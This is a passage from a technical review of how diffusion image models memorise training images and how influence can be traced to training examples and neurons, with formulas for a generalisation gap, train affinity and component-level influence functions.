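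No published study appears to have compared the spread of influence for memorised and new pictures of the same subject. Concept-TRAK's scores would need changes before they could be used for this comparison, because the method scales every gradient to length 1, which discards information about how large an effect was. A random sample of 100,000 training images would also probably miss a memorised photograph. The sample contains about one in 20,000 of LAION's English pairs, so even a photograph with 50 duplicates has only about a one in 400 chance of appearing in it.

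Computing the training gradients for those 100,000 images took Park and colleagues 32 hours on one processor. At that rate, two billion images would take about 73 years. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to reproduce influence rankings from the diffusion model's activations, without computing gradients for each new query. This could make larger searches practical, but the network scores whole images, not concepts.

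### Structural memorisation

A model can also favour its training data without copying any one image. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, call this structural memorisation: a systematic difference in how a model treats training images and unseen ones, whether or not it produces copies. They measure it by adding the same amount of noise $\sigma$ to training images and to validation images, which the model never trained on, and comparing the reconstruction errors:

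$$G(\sigma) = \frac{L_{\text{val}}(\sigma)}{L_{\text{train}}(\sigma)} - 1$$

Errors of 0.12 on validation images and 0.10 on training images give a gap of 0.2. In image generators trained on ImageNet and CIFAR, the gap grew with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. It was largest at intermediate noise levels.

A simplified model explains why. A perfect denoiser for a finite training set predicts a weighted average of the training images $y_i$:

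$$y^*(x,\sigma) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A perfect denoiser predicts the average of all the training images when the noise is very strong, and the nearest training image when it is very weak. It can generate only training images, so a real model depends on its errors to draw anything new. In the simplified model, Kaiser and Kollmann placed training and validation points alternately around a circle. Adding error smoothed the predictions between the training points and reduced the gap.

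To study generation itself, they took unfinished images, let the model predict the final result, and measured its similarity to the 20 nearest images of the same class. If $S_{\text{train}}$ is the average similarity to training images and $S_{\text{val}}$ the average similarity to validation images, the train affinity is

$$B = S_{\text{train}} - S_{\text{val}}$$

The affinity was positive and grew with longer training and larger models. Similarity to the validation images did not fall, so the generated images came closer to real images in general and even closer to the training set.

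This is an intermediate case because the preference for the training data is real but has no single source. Both measures are averages, so they can't replace attribution to particular images. Memorising 112 images out of two billion would not noticeably affect the gap.

Captions may make the effect stronger. When Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a model on CIFAR-10 with the images divided into more and more classes, the gap grew, mainly at higher noise levels. They regard text-to-image models as an extreme case, because a detailed caption can apply to very few images. However, they tested only models that take a class label.

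### Linking training images to neurons

In diffusion models, nobody appears to have traced individual concept neurons or memorisation neurons back to the training images that produced them. The closest work is by Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*. They split an image's score into contributions from 256 groups of weights and learned how much to count each group:

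$$\text{score}(x_i) = \sum_j w_j\,s_j(x_i)$$

Here $s_j(x_i)$ is the score from group $j$ alone. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on 600 synthetic images, 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds, then generated images that combined these elements in new ways. They learned the $w_j$ using other subjects, styles and backgrounds. The table shows what share of the ten highest-scoring training images had taught the model each element.

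| Groups weighted for | Subject | Style | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all equal) | 19.4% | 61.8% | 17.5% |
| Subject | 50.6% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| Style | 15.2% | 73.0% | 10.9% |
| Background | 29.8% | 41.4% | 26.6% |

Different layers therefore carry different information about the sources of a picture. In another experiment, the most informative gradients came from the up blocks and the output matrices of attention. The query, key and value matrices of cross-attention were less informative, although NeMo finds its neurons in value layers, perhaps because those neurons only trigger a copy that other layers produce. However, Li and colleagues studied a model retrained with LoRA, which may behave differently. They also grouped parameters by whole layers or large parts of layers, and did not switch any group off.

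Researchers have made the full connection in language models. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, restrict the influence function to the weights $\theta_n$ of one component and replace the output's loss with a measure $f$ of what that component does:

$$\mathcal{I}_n(x_i) = -\nabla_{\theta_n}\mathcal{L}(x_i)^{T}\,H_n^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_n} f$$

The minus sign appears because this version estimates the effect of giving a training example more weight rather than less. This estimate was applied to attention heads that continue repeated patterns in a text. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the data, made these heads form later, and repeating those examples made them form earlier. Removing or repeating random examples had little effect. The heads eventually formed either way, so no small set of examples was essential for them.

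For Stable Diffusion, $\theta_n$ could be the 768 incoming weights of neuron 25, and $f$ its average output for captions about people. It would support calling the neuron a concept neuron if varied portraits had the most influence on $f$, while the neuron would look more like a memorisation neuron if one photograph and its duplicates did. This evidence would come from the training data, whereas the current labels depend on which prompts a search compares. The result would still depend on the prompts chosen for $f$. Because a value layer receives only text, images with similar captions would also tend to get similar influence scores even if they looked different.

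The result would also need a retraining test, which is more practical with a small model. Researchers could train one on varied pictures of a subject plus many duplicates of one picture, then repeat the last part of the training twice, once without the duplicates and once without the varied pictures. Both runs should start from the same checkpoint, since neuron 25 in one model may not correspond to neuron 25 in a separately trained model. A memorisation neuron should lose its role when the duplicates are removed, while a concept neuron should keep its role as long as the varied pictures remain.
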